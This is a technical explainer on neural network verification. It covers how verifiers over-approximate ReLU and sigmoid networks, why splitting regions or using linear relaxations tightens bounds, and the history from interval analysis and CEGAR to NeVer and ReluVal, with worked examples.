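# Abstraction refinement in neural network verification: how problems are split, and when a finer abstraction gives a tighter result

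## What a verifier proves and what it means to refine an abstraction

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in some region. For example, the region might contain every picture that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel, and correct behaviour might mean giving them all the same label. Testing cannot prove this, because a finite test set cannot cover the region's infinitely many inputs. A verifier is a program that attempts the proof. It usually works on an abstraction, a simpler object that allows everything the network can do and possibly more. If the abstraction is too coarse to settle the question, the verifier refines it, which means replacing it with a finer one. For instance, the verifier may split the input region into smaller pieces or treat the two cases of a single neuron separately.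 Whether the extra work gives a better answer depends on the details of the refinement.

### Networks and queries

Much of the literature concerns feedforward networks with ReLU activations, where ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Each hidden layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and replaces every negative result with zero, so V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i). The output layer does not apply ReLU. Because ReLU is linear on each side of zero, the network reduces to a linear function once we fix which side of zero each hidden neuron's input falls on.

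*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) formulates the verifier's task as a verification query ⟨N, P, Q⟩, where N is the network, P is a condition on the input and Q is a condition on the output. The verifier determines whether some input x satisfies P while N(x) satisfies Q. Q is the negation of the property that one hopes to prove, so UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that no input violates the property and it holds. SAT (satisfiable) means that an input violates the property and is a counterexample.

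An early and much-used set of queries comes from aviation. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. There are 45 of these networks, with 300 ReLU neurons each. They take in the distance, direction and speed of an approaching aircraft and give a score to each of five advisories, one of which is "clear of conflict". One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1500 when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the drone flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. In the query, P consists of the three inequalities on distance and speed, and Q is "the score exceeds 1500".

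Many properties involve several outputs at once. A classifier is robust around an image if the right class scores higher than every other class, so the property is violated if any other class scores at least as high. Elboher and colleagues assume a single output y and a violation of the form y > c, but this excludes few properties because added neurons can combine several outputs into one. To express the disjunction "y₂ > y₁ or y₂ > y₃", they add two neurons, ReLU(y₂ − y₁) and ReLU(y₂ − y₃), and a third that sums them. The sum is positive exactly when at least one of the two inequalities holds.

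A verifier can return "unknown" instead of SAT or UNSAT, which is safer than guessing. In the field's annual competition, each specification describes a counterexample, so SAT means that one exists and UNSAT means that none does. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct SAT or UNSAT answer earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150, as many as fifteen correct answers earn. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must prove it, since it should be able to produce the offending input.

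### Why exact answers are expensive

A network with n hidden neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active neurons (positive input) and inactive ones (negative input). Katz and colleagues point out that a solver that splits every ReLU into these two cases can end up with that many subproblems, which would mean 2³⁰⁰ for a single ACAS Xu network. Their own solver does far better in practice because it can leave many ReLUs unsplit, but the worst case remains. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

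*Reluplex* contained a proof of this, but the proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, repaired. One half of the argument shows that the problem is no harder than NP. Guess, for every ReLU, the side of zero on which its input lies; what remains is a linear program, and polynomial-time algorithms for those are standard. (The 2017 version guessed the violating input itself, without showing that one of manageable size exists.)

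The other half shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three literals each. The proof has to make real-valued inputs behave like truth values. The 2017 construction was meant to confine each input to a small distance ε from 0 or 1, but it also allows an input of 2ε. Sälzer and Lange instead use ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) for each of the n variables. This is the distance of x from ½, and on [0, 1] it reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1. Their network, which has one hidden layer and one output, adds up these n distances and subtracts ReLU(1 − t) for each clause, where t is the number of true literals in the clause. The subtracted term is 0 if the clause has a true literal and 1 if it has none. The output can therefore reach n/2 only when every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every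 clause is satisfied, so a verifier that could decide whether the network ever outputs n/2 could also decide 3SAT.

Later work shows that some restrictions that were hoped to make verification easier do not. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that checking a bound on a single output stays hard with one hidden layer, for every threshold and every input region that contains an open set. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the running time of brute-force enumeration has essentially the best possible dependence on the number of inputs, even when the weights are small and sparse. These are worst-case results. A particular trained network may be much easier to verify, and practical verifiers rely on that possibility.

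### Abstraction, soundness and completeness

Suppose the property is N(x) ≤ c for every x in the region. Any function N̄ with N(x) ≤ N̄(x) on that region can serve as an abstraction (or over-approximation), because if N̄ never exceeds c there, neither does N. Elboher and colleagues use a smaller network as N̄, but it can be a much cruder function.

Intervals are the crudest abstraction in common use. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, replaces each operation f of the network with an operation fᵃ on intervals, and calls fᵃ sound if f(x) lies in fᵃ([l, u]) for every x in [l, u]. For a weighted sum, the lower end of the output interval is the sum of the smallest values each term can take, and the upper end is the sum of the largest. For ReLU, or any other increasing function, the function is applied to both ends. If every rule is sound, so is the chain of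 them, since the true value stays inside the interval at each step. Passing bounds through the network layer by layer in this way is called bound propagation.

Soundness is also a property of whole verifiers. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, call a verifier sound if a property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. A complete verifier, given enough time, settles every query. Every method in their survey is sound, but many are incomplete because they over-approximate. The outputs that the abstraction allows can exceed the permitted limit even when all the true outputs stay within it. The verifier may then find a spurious counterexample, an input that violates the property in the abstraction but not in the network. Running the network on that input shows that the counterexample is spurious. Reluplex is complete because,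 at worst, it can split on every ReLU, leaving linear problems that the simplex algorithm solves in finitely many steps.

A verifier often guarantees a number, called the verified quantity. This may be a lower bound on a probability, but the simplest kind is an upper bound u on an output f over a region R. Write f* for the true maximum of f on R. Soundness requires u ≥ f*, and the verifier proves f ≤ c on R when u ≤ c. Refinement is for the case f* ≤ c < u, where the property is true but the verifier cannot show it.

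### Two claims about refinement

Refining an abstraction means replacing it with a finer one that still allows every behaviour of the network. "Finer" means that the construction has more pieces, neurons or constraints. A proof must then show that the resulting bound u′ is still sound (u′ ≥ f*) and no looser than the original bound u (u′ ≤ u).

Neither claim implies the other. If both bounds are sound, u and u′ are both at least f*, but either one may be smaller. An unsound refinement can produce a u′ that is well below u but false, because it is also below f*. A verifier that uses an unsound refinement may certify a dangerous network, whereas a sound refinement that gives a looser bound only wastes time, since the verifier can keep the smaller of the two valid bounds.

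For splitting, the first claim has a short proof. A cover of R is a set of pieces R₁, …, R_k that together contain all of R; a partition is a cover whose pieces do not overlap. Suppose the verifier has a sound bound u_i for each piece, meaning that f(x) ≤ u_i for every x in R_i, and let U be the largest of these bounds. Every x in R lies in at least one piece, say R_j, so f(x) ≤ u_j ≤ U. Therefore U is a sound bound for the whole of R.

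The argument requires the pieces to form a cover, but they may overlap, since a point in two pieces just satisfies two true bounds. The most common split in the field does overlap. When Reluplex splits on a neuron with input x, one branch has x ≥ 0 and the other has x ≤ 0, so both include zero. Katz and colleagues prove this step sound with a form of the cover argument. Any violating assignment has x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0, so it survives in at least one branch, and if both branches are UNSAT, no violating assignment exists. The pieces can't leave gaps, because even a single missing point could be the only violation. Overlap becomes a problem only when a verifier adds up quantities such as probabilities over the pieces, because it would count the shared part twice.

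### A worked example

The function f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is the absolute value of x, and also Sälzer and Lange's distance expression shifted half a unit to the left. As a network, it has one input, two hidden neurons with weights 1 and −1, and an output that adds them. The property to verify is f ≤ 1.2 on the region [−1, 1], which is true because the maximum of f there is 1. In the query, P is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and Q is y > 1.2.

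The interval rules give the following for the whole region and for the pieces of two different splits.

| Piece | Interval for ReLU(x) | Interval for ReLU(−x) | Upper bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 2 |
| [−1, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 1] | 1 |
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 0] | 1 |
| [−1, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 1] | 1.5 |
| [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1] | [0, 0] | 1 |

Without a split the bound is 2, which exceeds 1.2, so the verifier can't prove the property. The output could reach 2 only if both neurons output 1 at the same input, but the first does so only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1. The intervals don't record that the two neurons share an input. Albarghouthi calls intervals "non-relational" for this reason, and gives the example of x + (−x) with x in [0, 1], where the interval rules return [−1, 1] although the answer is always 0. In the two-neuron example, the abstraction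 allows, for example, an output of 2 at x = 1. The network actually outputs 1 there, so the counterexample is spurious.

Splitting at 0 gives a bound of 1 on each half, which proves the property. Splitting at 0.5 gives bounds of 1.5 and 1. The bound for the whole region is the larger of these, 1.5, which is lower than 2 but still too high to prove the property. Both splits produce two pieces and take the same amount of computation. On [−1, 1] each neuron is unstable, meaning that its input may be negative or positive. The split at 0 makes both neurons stable on both halves, while the split at 0.5 leaves them unstable on the larger piece.

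On a piece [a, b] with a < 0 < b, the interval bound is b + |a|, the width of the piece, while the true maximum is the larger of b and |a|. The bound is therefore too high by the smaller of the two. On a piece that lies entirely on one side of zero, the bound is exact. A split at any point s strictly inside the region thus gives an overall bound of 1 + |s|, which proves f ≤ 1.2 whenever s is within 0.2 of zero. The pieces may also overlap: [−1, 0.1] and [−0.1, 1] both have a bound of 1.1, so together they prove the property.

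After the unlucky split at 0.5, the verifier can keep its result for [0.5, 1] and work only on [−1, 0.5]. Splitting that piece at 0 gives bounds of 1 and 0.5, which completes the proof with three pieces instead of two. Bounding each piece and splitting again only those still undecided is called branch and bound.

No split pushed the bound above 2 in any of these cases. With interval bounds, this always holds if the rules satisfy a mild monotonicity condition, but the second claim can fail with other abstractions.

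### More pieces or a better description

Splitting keeps the crude description and applies it to smaller pieces. Another way to gain precision is to leave the region whole and use a more expressive description, one that can capture how quantities depend on each other. For an unstable ReLU whose input z lies in [l, u], a standard upper bound is the straight line through the points (l, 0) and (u, u). Albarghouthi writes it as λz + u(1 − λ) with slope λ = u/(u − l). ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above this chord between l and u. Linear constraints like this one that together enclose the graph of an activation function form a relaxation.

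With l = −1 and u = 1 the slope is ½. The first neuron has input x and satisfies ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. The second has input −x and satisfies ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two gives

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

The terms in x cancel, so the property follows without any split. Intervals could not produce this cancellation, because they reduce each neuron to a pair of numbers before the addition. The example is favorable to linear bounds. Both neurons enter the output with positive weight, so the proof needs only upper lines, and the sum of the two chords equals f at both ends of the region, where f is largest. In deeper networks, the relaxation of one layer feeds into the next, and linear bounds usually leave a gap too.

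A richer description also takes more computation per piece. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) puts polyhedra, which allow arbitrary linear constraints, at the precise, slow end and intervals at the loose, fast end, and adds that there is in general no single best sound choice. Even for one ReLU, the richer description is not tighter in every respect. Albarghouthi pairs the upper line with a parallel lower line λz, which gives a parallelogram with less area than the interval box. But on [−1, 1] the parallelogram reaches down to −½ at the left end, while the box stops at 0, so the box gives the better lower bound on that neuron.

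In practice, verifiers combine the two routes. α,β-CROWN, which Ladner and colleagues list in first place for 2026, passes linear bounds through the network and uses branch and bound to tighten them.

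## 1966 to 2010: interval subdivision, counterexample-guided refinement and the first use on neural networks

In the worked example, no split of the region pushed the interval bound above its original value of 2. This follows from a property of interval arithmetic that Ramon Moore set out in *Interval Analysis* (1966) and covered again in a later textbook with Kearfott and Cloud, *Introduction to Interval Analysis*. Neural network verifiers also use two ideas from computer science. Abstract interpretation (1977) explains why a chain of sound steps is itself sound, and counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (2000) is a method of using failed proofs to find where to refine. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella used all three to verify a small network.

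### Inclusion isotonicity

An interval rule F takes an interval and returns an interval. It is inclusion isotonic if shrinking the input never takes the output outside the old one:

X ⊆ X′ implies F(X) ⊆ F(X′).

For a rule with two inputs, the condition is that if each new input interval lies inside the old one, the new output interval lies inside the old output interval. A ReLU network needs only three operations, and all three meet this condition. Suppose [a, b] ⊆ [a′, b′], which means a′ ≤ a and b ≤ b′.

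- Addition: if also [c, d] ⊆ [c′, d′], then a′ + c′ ≤ a + c and b + d ≤ b′ + d′. Hence [a + c, b + d] ⊆ [a′ + c′, b′ + d′].
- Scaling by a weight w: if w ≥ 0, then wa′ ≤ wa and wb ≤ wb′, so [wa, wb] ⊆ [wa′, wb′]. If w < 0, the ends swap places and the inequalities reverse, so [wb, wa] ⊆ [wb′, wa′].
- ReLU: the function never decreases, so ReLU(a′) ≤ ReLU(a) and ReLU(b) ≤ ReLU(b′).

Adding a bias is addition with a one-point interval. The argument for ReLU works for any increasing activation function, including the sigmoid.

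The rest follows by induction over the layers. For a region R and a piece R_j ⊆ R, each input interval for R_j lies inside the corresponding interval for R. If this is true after layer i − 1, it is also true after layer i, because each neuron only scales, adds and applies ReLU. The output upper bound u_j for each piece is therefore at most the bound u for the whole region. The bound after splitting is the largest u_j, so splitting never loosens an interval bound, regardless of where the cuts fall or how many there are. Splitting can, however, loosen some of the tighter linear bounds used in later verifiers.

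Isotonicity also yields soundness if F is exact on single points, meaning that F([x, x]) = [f(x), f(x)]. For any x in X, the interval [x, x] lies inside X, so F([x, x]) lies inside F(X), and F(X) therefore contains f(x). This result is the fundamental theorem of interval analysis. In *(Extended) Interval Analysis*, Brucker and Stell (2025) proved it in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step by machine. Their library also contains checked proofs that addition, subtraction and multiplication are inclusion isotonic, and that compositions of inclusion isotonic functions are too.

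### The dependency problem

Isotonicity guarantees that splitting never loosens the bounds, but it doesn't determine how much splitting tightens them. In Albarghouthi's example, x + (−x), the interval rules return [−1, 1] on [0, 1] because they treat each occurrence of x as if it varied independently. This is called the dependency problem, and it can arise whenever a variable occurs more than once in a formula.

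If we write the example as x − x and cut [0, 1] into n equal pieces, interval subtraction, which computes [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c], returns [−1/n, 1/n] on each piece [k/n, (k + 1)/n]. Every piece gives the same interval, so the result for the whole region is also [−1/n, 1/n]. The error shrinks in proportion to the width of the pieces, from 1 without splitting to 0.1 with ten pieces and 0.001 with a thousand, but it never reaches zero. Simplifying x − x to 0 before using intervals removes the error without any splitting. In general, the interval result depends on how the formula is written. For example, on [0, 1], x(1 − x) gives [0, 1], while the equivalent x − x² gives [−1, 1].

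The same rate holds for networks. When intervals are added, their widths add, and scaling by w multiplies the width by |w|. A bias leaves the width alone, and ReLU cannot increase it because its slope is never more than 1. So if no side of an input piece is longer than w, the output interval is at most Lw wide. To find L for a network with one output, replace every weight with its absolute value, multiply the layer matrices together and add up the entries of the resulting row. The output interval for a piece contains f(x) for every x in the piece, so its upper end exceeds f(x) by at most Lw. With U for the largest upper bound over all pieces and f* for the true maximum, this gives

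f* ≤ U ≤ f* + Lw.

The bound therefore converges to the true maximum as the pieces shrink. In their main theorem, which is machine-checked, Brucker and Stell prove this convergence for functions whose interval rule is inclusion isotonic and Lipschitz continuous (the output width is at most a constant times the input width).

If f* < c, pieces with w ≤ (c − f*)/L are certain to prove f ≤ c. For the network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], L is 2, f* is 1 and the threshold was 1.2, so the guarantee requires twenty pieces of width 0.1, but two pieces were enough when the cut fell at 0. A refinement method therefore has to choose its cuts well, especially with several inputs, since cutting each side into ten parts makes a million boxes for a network with six inputs.

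### Abstraction and concretization maps

Interval arithmetic is one example of a general scheme, abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analyzing programs. The scheme connects sets of real values with simpler abstract objects. An abstraction map α turns a set into an abstract object, and a concretization map γ turns an abstract object back into the set that it represents. Pulina and Tacchella use closed intervals as the abstract objects and define

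α(X) = [min X, max X] and γ([a, b]) = {x : a ≤ x ≤ b}.

Since α(X) is the smallest interval around X, we have X ⊆ γ(α(X)). The inclusion can be strict. For example, the set {0, 1} becomes [0, 1], which also represents 0.5. Starting from an interval loses nothing, because α(γ([a, b])) = [a, b]. Both maps also preserve inclusion. A pair of maps with these properties is a Galois connection.

The soundness condition for interval rules carries over to other abstract objects. An abstract step fᵃ is sound for f if, for every abstract object A,

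f(γ(A)) ⊆ γ(fᵃ(A)).

If gᵃ is sound for the next step g, then

g(f(γ(A))) ⊆ g(γ(fᵃ(A))) ⊆ γ(gᵃ(fᵃ(A))).

The first inclusion holds because fᵃ is sound and g maps a larger set to a larger set. The second holds because gᵃ is sound. Repeating the argument layer by layer proves that the analysis of the whole network is sound. The argument doesn't depend on the abstract objects being intervals, so a verifier's designer can switch to richer objects and only has to check that each operation is sound on its own.

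Splitting a region is one way to get richer abstract objects. We let an abstract object be a finite list of boxes, let γ map the list to the union of its boxes, and apply fᵃ to each box. This is sound for the same reason that splitting a region into a cover is sound. A one-box list behaves as before, but longer lists can describe sets that no single box can. Brucker and Stell formalize arithmetic on lists of intervals in one dimension.

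In the example with ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), the single box that encloses the two neurons' outputs on [−1, 1] is [0, 1] × [0, 1]. It contains the impossible point (1, 1), which causes the loose bound of 2. Cutting the input at 0 gives a list of two boxes, {0} × [0, 1] and [0, 1] × {0}. Neither contains (1, 1), because the two neurons are never positive together.

### Letting counterexamples choose the refinement

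In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000) addressed where to refine an abstraction in model checking. Model checking explores the states of a system, such as a chip design, to decide whether every run meets a specification. Real designs have far too many states to explore, so the method groups them into abstract states. One abstract state has a transition to another if at least one real state in the first leads to a real state in the second. Every real run then has an abstract counterpart, so a property that holds for all abstract runs holds for all real ones.

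The converse fails, as Clarke and colleagues show with a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. Merging green and yellow into a single state "go" creates a transition from "go" to itself, because green leads to yellow. The abstract light can therefore stay on "go" forever, which violates the specification that red always returns. The real light never does this, so the counterexample is spurious.

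Their procedure, now known as CEGAR, is a loop:

1. Build an initial abstraction. Two states share an abstract state if no condition in the program or the specification tells them apart. For instance, if x and y range over {0, 1, 2} and the conditions are x = y, x < y and y = 2, the nine combinations fall into five abstract states.
2. Check the abstract model. If it meets the specification, so does the system, and the loop ends.
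3. Otherwise, replay the abstract counterexample on the system. If a real run follows it, report a violation and stop.
4. If no real run follows it, split an abstract state so that this counterexample disappears, and return to step 2.

The replay in step 3 tracks sets of states. S₁ contains the initial states in the first abstract state on the path. Each later S_i contains the states in the i-th abstract state that the system can reach in one step from S_{i−1}. If some S_i is empty, the counterexample is spurious.

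In one of the paper's examples, a system has states 1 to 12, grouped in threes, and the abstract counterexample passes through the four groups in order. The replay gives S₁ = {1, 2, 3}, S₂ = {4, 5, 6}, S₃ = {9} and S₄ = ∅. The path breaks in the third group, {7, 8, 9}. Along this path, the system can reach state 9, which has no transition into the fourth group, but not state 7, which has one. The abstract model allowed the path only because 7 and 9 shared an abstract state, so the refinement has to separate them. After the split, the part with 9 has no transition to the fourth group and the part with 7 has none from the second, so the path no longer exists.

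State 8 is neither reachable along the path nor connected to the fourth group, so it can go on either side. Clarke and colleagues prove that such free choices make it NP-hard to find the coarsest refinement that separates the two kinds of state. Their program puts all the free states on the side of state 7 and solves the remaining problem in polynomial time, but it may create more abstract states than necessary.

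The refinement loop always ends because the system is finite. Each refinement divides an abstract state into non-empty parts, so a system with N states allows at most N − 1 refinements. Each check must also end, as it does when it replays a finite path. For a counterexample that loops forever, Clarke and colleagues show that it is enough to unroll the loop as many times as its smallest abstract state has concrete states. Their guarantee covers specifications whose counterexamples are all paths or loops of this sort.

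On a benchmark model of a PCI bus, the method was more than four times as fast as the same model checker with a simpler reduction, though it made little difference on some small designs. The most convincing test was a Fujitsu multimedia processor, which still had about 500 registers after the company's engineers had simplified the design by hand. Two other model checkers failed on it, but the CEGAR program found a previously unnoticed bug with only three refinements.

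A network with real-valued inputs has infinitely many possible inputs, so the counting argument doesn't apply directly. Methods that merge neurons and later separate them can still use it, because in the worst case they return to the original network, which has finitely many neurons.

### The first neural network

Pulina and Tacchella were, as far as they knew, the first to apply formal verification to this kind of machine learning. Their network has six inputs, one hidden layer of three neurons, and one output. It predicts the position, along one axis, of the end of a PUMA 500 industrial robot arm from the angles of its six joints. The positions in the 141 training examples were all between −0.35 and 0.35 meters. Pulina and Tacchella wanted to prove that the network's output stays within a given range for every allowed input.

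The hidden neurons use the logistic sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Interval bounds for σ are easy to compute because it is increasing, but HySAT, the solver Pulina and Tacchella used, received the problem as linear constraints joined by "and", "or" and "not", so they replaced the curve with a staircase of boxes. The slope of σ is at most ¼, its value at 0, so σ rises by at most p/4 over any step of length p. They bounded σ on an interval by rounding both ends down to a multiple of p, applying σ, and adding p/4 at the upper end. With p = 0.5, the interval [0.6, 1.2] gives a lower bound of σ(0.5) ≈ 0.622 and an upper bound of σ(1) + 0.125 ≈ 0.856. The exact range is about [0.646, 0.769]. A single box covers each tail, where the curve is within p/4 of 0 or 1. The network's other operations use interval addition and multiplication, and the abstract network is sound by the composition argument.

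Their tool, NeVer, uses HySAT to search for a box of inputs on which the abstract output leaves the permitted range. If none exists, the network is safe. Otherwise NeVer runs the real network on the midpoint of the box. If the real output is also out of range, the network is unsafe; if not, NeVer divides p by 1.1 and tries again. The counterexample determines when the abstraction is refined but not where, because a smaller p changes the staircase everywhere, so Pulina and Tacchella call their loop "counterexample triggered" instead of "counterexample guided".

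The loop may never terminate. If the network's largest output exactly equals the permitted maximum, there is no violation to find, but the added p/4 can keep the abstract output above that maximum however small p becomes.

A round of refinement can also make some bounds looser, although Pulina and Tacchella state, without a proof, that a smaller p always gives an interval inside the old one. Dividing p by 1.1 moves the edges of the steps. At x = 0.5, the staircase with p = 0.5 gives a lower bound of σ(0.5) ≈ 0.622. After one refinement, p is about 0.4545, x rounds down to 0.4545, and the lower bound falls to about 0.612. For a network that outputs −σ(x), the upper bound at this point would rise from −0.622 to −0.612. The refined abstraction is still sound, so the looser bounds do not lead to a wrong answer.

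Pulina and Tacchella started with p = 0.5 and tried one output range after another. The times are in CPU seconds on a 2.13 GHz desktop machine.

| Output range (meters) | Result | Rounds | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 | unsafe | 8 | 1.95 |
| ±0.450 | unsafe | 9 | 3.15 |
| ±0.550 | unsafe | 12 | 6.87 |
| ±0.575 | safe | 11 | 6.16 |
| ±0.600 | safe | 1 | 0.79 |
| ±0.650 | safe | 1 | 0.80 |

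The tightest range NeVer could prove was ±0.575, 64% wider than the range of the training data. The two hardest queries lie on either side of the boundary between safe and unsafe, where a coarse abstraction is least likely to be enough. Even there, proving the property only required lowering p to about 0.19.

For the easy range of ±0.65, starting with a small p would have taken far longer and given the same answer, which is the paper's best argument for refining only on demand. HySAT returned "safe" in 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and about 27 hours with p = 0.005. The staircase for each neuron has about eight steps between the tails at p = 0.5 and about 2,700 at p = 0.005.

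Pulina and Tacchella also used spurious counterexamples to repair the network. For one of them, the network predicted a position of 0.484 meters where a simulator gave 0.17. The prediction was within the ±0.575 range under test but badly wrong. They added this input to the training data with the simulator's answer and retrained the network, after which NeVer could prove ±0.4. Adding a second counterexample brought the range down to ±0.355. As a control, they retrained ten networks in each round with a random extra example instead, and the best ranges were ±0.47 and ±0.4. An automatic version, which uses the network's own output as the label and needs no simulator, reached ±0.45. Retraining changes the network rather than its abstraction, so soundness proofs for refinement don't apply. Pulina and Tacchella report that retraining on one more example sometimes made a previously provable range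 unprovable.

The blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016) points out how limited the case study is, since even a beginner's exercise in digit recognition uses a far larger network. It adds that one could calculate the arm's position directly from its joint angles, and that a program could enforce an output range by clipping the output. It also raises the question of what an output range would mean for a classifier. These objections concern the example more than the method, and robustness properties of the kind described earlier have since resolved the last one.

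### From triggered to guided refinement

Later work used the counterexample to refine the abstraction of sigmoid networks. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) looks for neurons whose input a and output b in the spurious counterexample form a point (a, b) off the activation curve. If the point is above the curve, the method adds an upper bound of two line segments that excludes it. A single line is sometimes not enough, because the left half of the sigmoid curves upward and a straight line that stays above the whole curve may have to pass well above it at a.

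Two segments that meet on the curve at a avoid this. For the logistic sigmoid, a simple choice is a horizontal line at height σ(a) to the left and a line of slope ¼ to the right. The first is a valid upper bound because σ is increasing, and the second because its slope never exceeds ¼. At a the bound equals σ(a), so it rules out b. A similar construction works for points below the curve. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the method and notes that two segments are always enough to exclude a counterexample. The 2022 paper proves that the refined abstraction remains sound. It also lets the user stop before every violated neuron has a new bound, since adding all of them at once may be too aggressive.

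Using counterexamples to guide refinement does not always help. Demarchi and Guidotti (2022), in *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, added this guidance to NeVer2, the successor of NeVer, for ReLU networks. Their algorithm first over-approximates every unstable neuron with a triangle. If this fails to prove the property, the algorithm searches for an input whose real output is in or near the unsafe part of the abstract output. If that input does not violate the property, the algorithm scores each neuron by the area of its triangle and its relevance to the input, then treats the highest-scoring neurons exactly in a second and final pass. In tests on ACAS Xu networks, this performed no better than NeVer2's earlier heuristic, which used no counterexample.

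## From 2017: splitting the input region

The ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues verified with Reluplex in 2017 have only five inputs, so a verifier can cut the input region into small boxes and bound the output on each one in a reasonable time. In 2018, researchers at Columbia University built a verifier called ReluVal on this idea and found it about 200 times as fast as Reluplex on average. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so for larger inputs it is important to choose the cuts well and use tight relaxations on each box.

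### Bisection

Suppose the property is f ≤ c on a box-shaped region. Bisection keeps a list of undecided boxes, which at first holds only the whole region, and repeats four steps:

1. Take a box from the list and compute a sound upper bound on f over it.
2. If the bound is at most c, the box is finished.
3. Otherwise, run the network at the midpoint of the box. If the output exceeds c, report this input as a counterexample and stop.
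4. If it doesn't, choose an input dimension, halve the box along it and put both halves on the list.

When the list is empty, the finished boxes cover the region, so the property holds. ReluVal reports a timeout if it reaches a preset number of iterations first.

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the method with a toy network that steers an aircraft. Its inputs are an intruder's distance x, between 4 and 6, and angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The property to verify is that the output never exceeds 20.

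| Method | Output interval |
|---|---|
| Plain intervals, whole box | [0, 22] |
| Plain intervals, x halved at 5 | [1, 21] |
| Plain intervals, y halved at 3 | [2, 20] |
| Symbolic intervals, whole box | [6, 16] |

An output of 22 would need the first neuron to be at its maximum of 27, at x = 6 and y = 5, and the second to be at its minimum of 5, at x = 4 and y = 1. Halving the range of y removes enough of this error to prove the property, but halving the range of x does not.

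### Symbolic intervals and the choice of dimension

The last row of the table needs no cut. For each neuron, ReluVal stores a lower and an upper linear function of the inputs instead of two numbers. Both hidden neurons are always positive in the toy example, so the output is exactly (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16.

For a weighted sum, the new upper function combines the upper functions of the neurons with positive weights and the lower functions of those with negative weights. The new lower function does the reverse. At a ReLU there are three cases:

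- If the lower function is never negative on the box, both functions pass through unchanged.
- If the upper function is never positive, both become 0.
- In all other cases, the lower function becomes 0. The upper function stays if it is never negative on the box; otherwise, its largest value replaces it.

Replacing a function with a constant discards its dependence on the inputs. For f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], this happens at both neurons, and the symbolic bound is 2, the same as the plain interval bound. Splitting the interval at 0 makes every neuron stable and the bound exact. Splitting thus helps symbolic intervals by shrinking the ranges and leaving fewer unstable neurons. Wang and colleagues measured 85.67% less error in the output bounds with symbolic intervals than with plain intervals.

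To choose which dimension to split, ReluVal estimates how strongly each input affects the output. It works backward from the output, multiplying weights and ReLU derivatives to get an interval for each input's partial derivative. The ReLU derivative is 0 or 1 for a stable neuron and the interval [0, 1] for an unstable one. ReluVal then multiplies the largest absolute value in each input's interval by the width of that input's range, and halves the range of the input with the highest product. In the toy example, x scores 1 × 2 = 2 and y scores 2 × 4 = 8, so ReluVal would split y, which is the cut that works.

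ReluVal uses the same intervals to detect when the output only rises or only falls as an input grows. It then checks just the two end values of that input instead of splitting its range.

Wang and colleagues tested fifteen properties of the ACAS Xu networks, ten of them from the Reluplex paper, and ReluVal settled them all. ReluVal took less than four hours on one property that Reluplex had left undecided after five days. Part of this speedup may come from using several processor cores, since ReluVal can check separate boxes in parallel and Reluplex is hard to parallelize. ReluVal also found about 50% more violating inputs than a leading gradient-based attack, whose results depend on where its search starts.

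Rounding errors can make any such program unsound. ReluVal rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up at every step, so the true value stays inside the interval despite 32-bit arithmetic. Wang and colleagues report that some of Reluplex's counterexamples were false alarms caused by rounding.

### How many boxes are enough

The excess is at most Lw on a box whose longest side is w, by the earlier Lipschitz bound. If bisection always halves the longest side, we can use this bound to work out when it must stop.

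If the true maximum f* is below c, all boxes reach the sufficient width (c − f*)/L after finitely many cuts. If f* is above c, some box on the list always contains an input x* with f(x*) = f*. The midpoint of this box is within w/2 of x* in every coordinate, so the output there is at least f* − Lw/2. Once w is less than 2(f* − c)/L, the midpoint is a counterexample.

This guarantee is missing only when f* = c. The property is then true, but the bounds may approach c forever without reaching it, as they do for x − x with a threshold of 0. The same arguments apply to ReluVal, because Wang and colleagues prove that its symbolic intervals always lie inside the plain ones.

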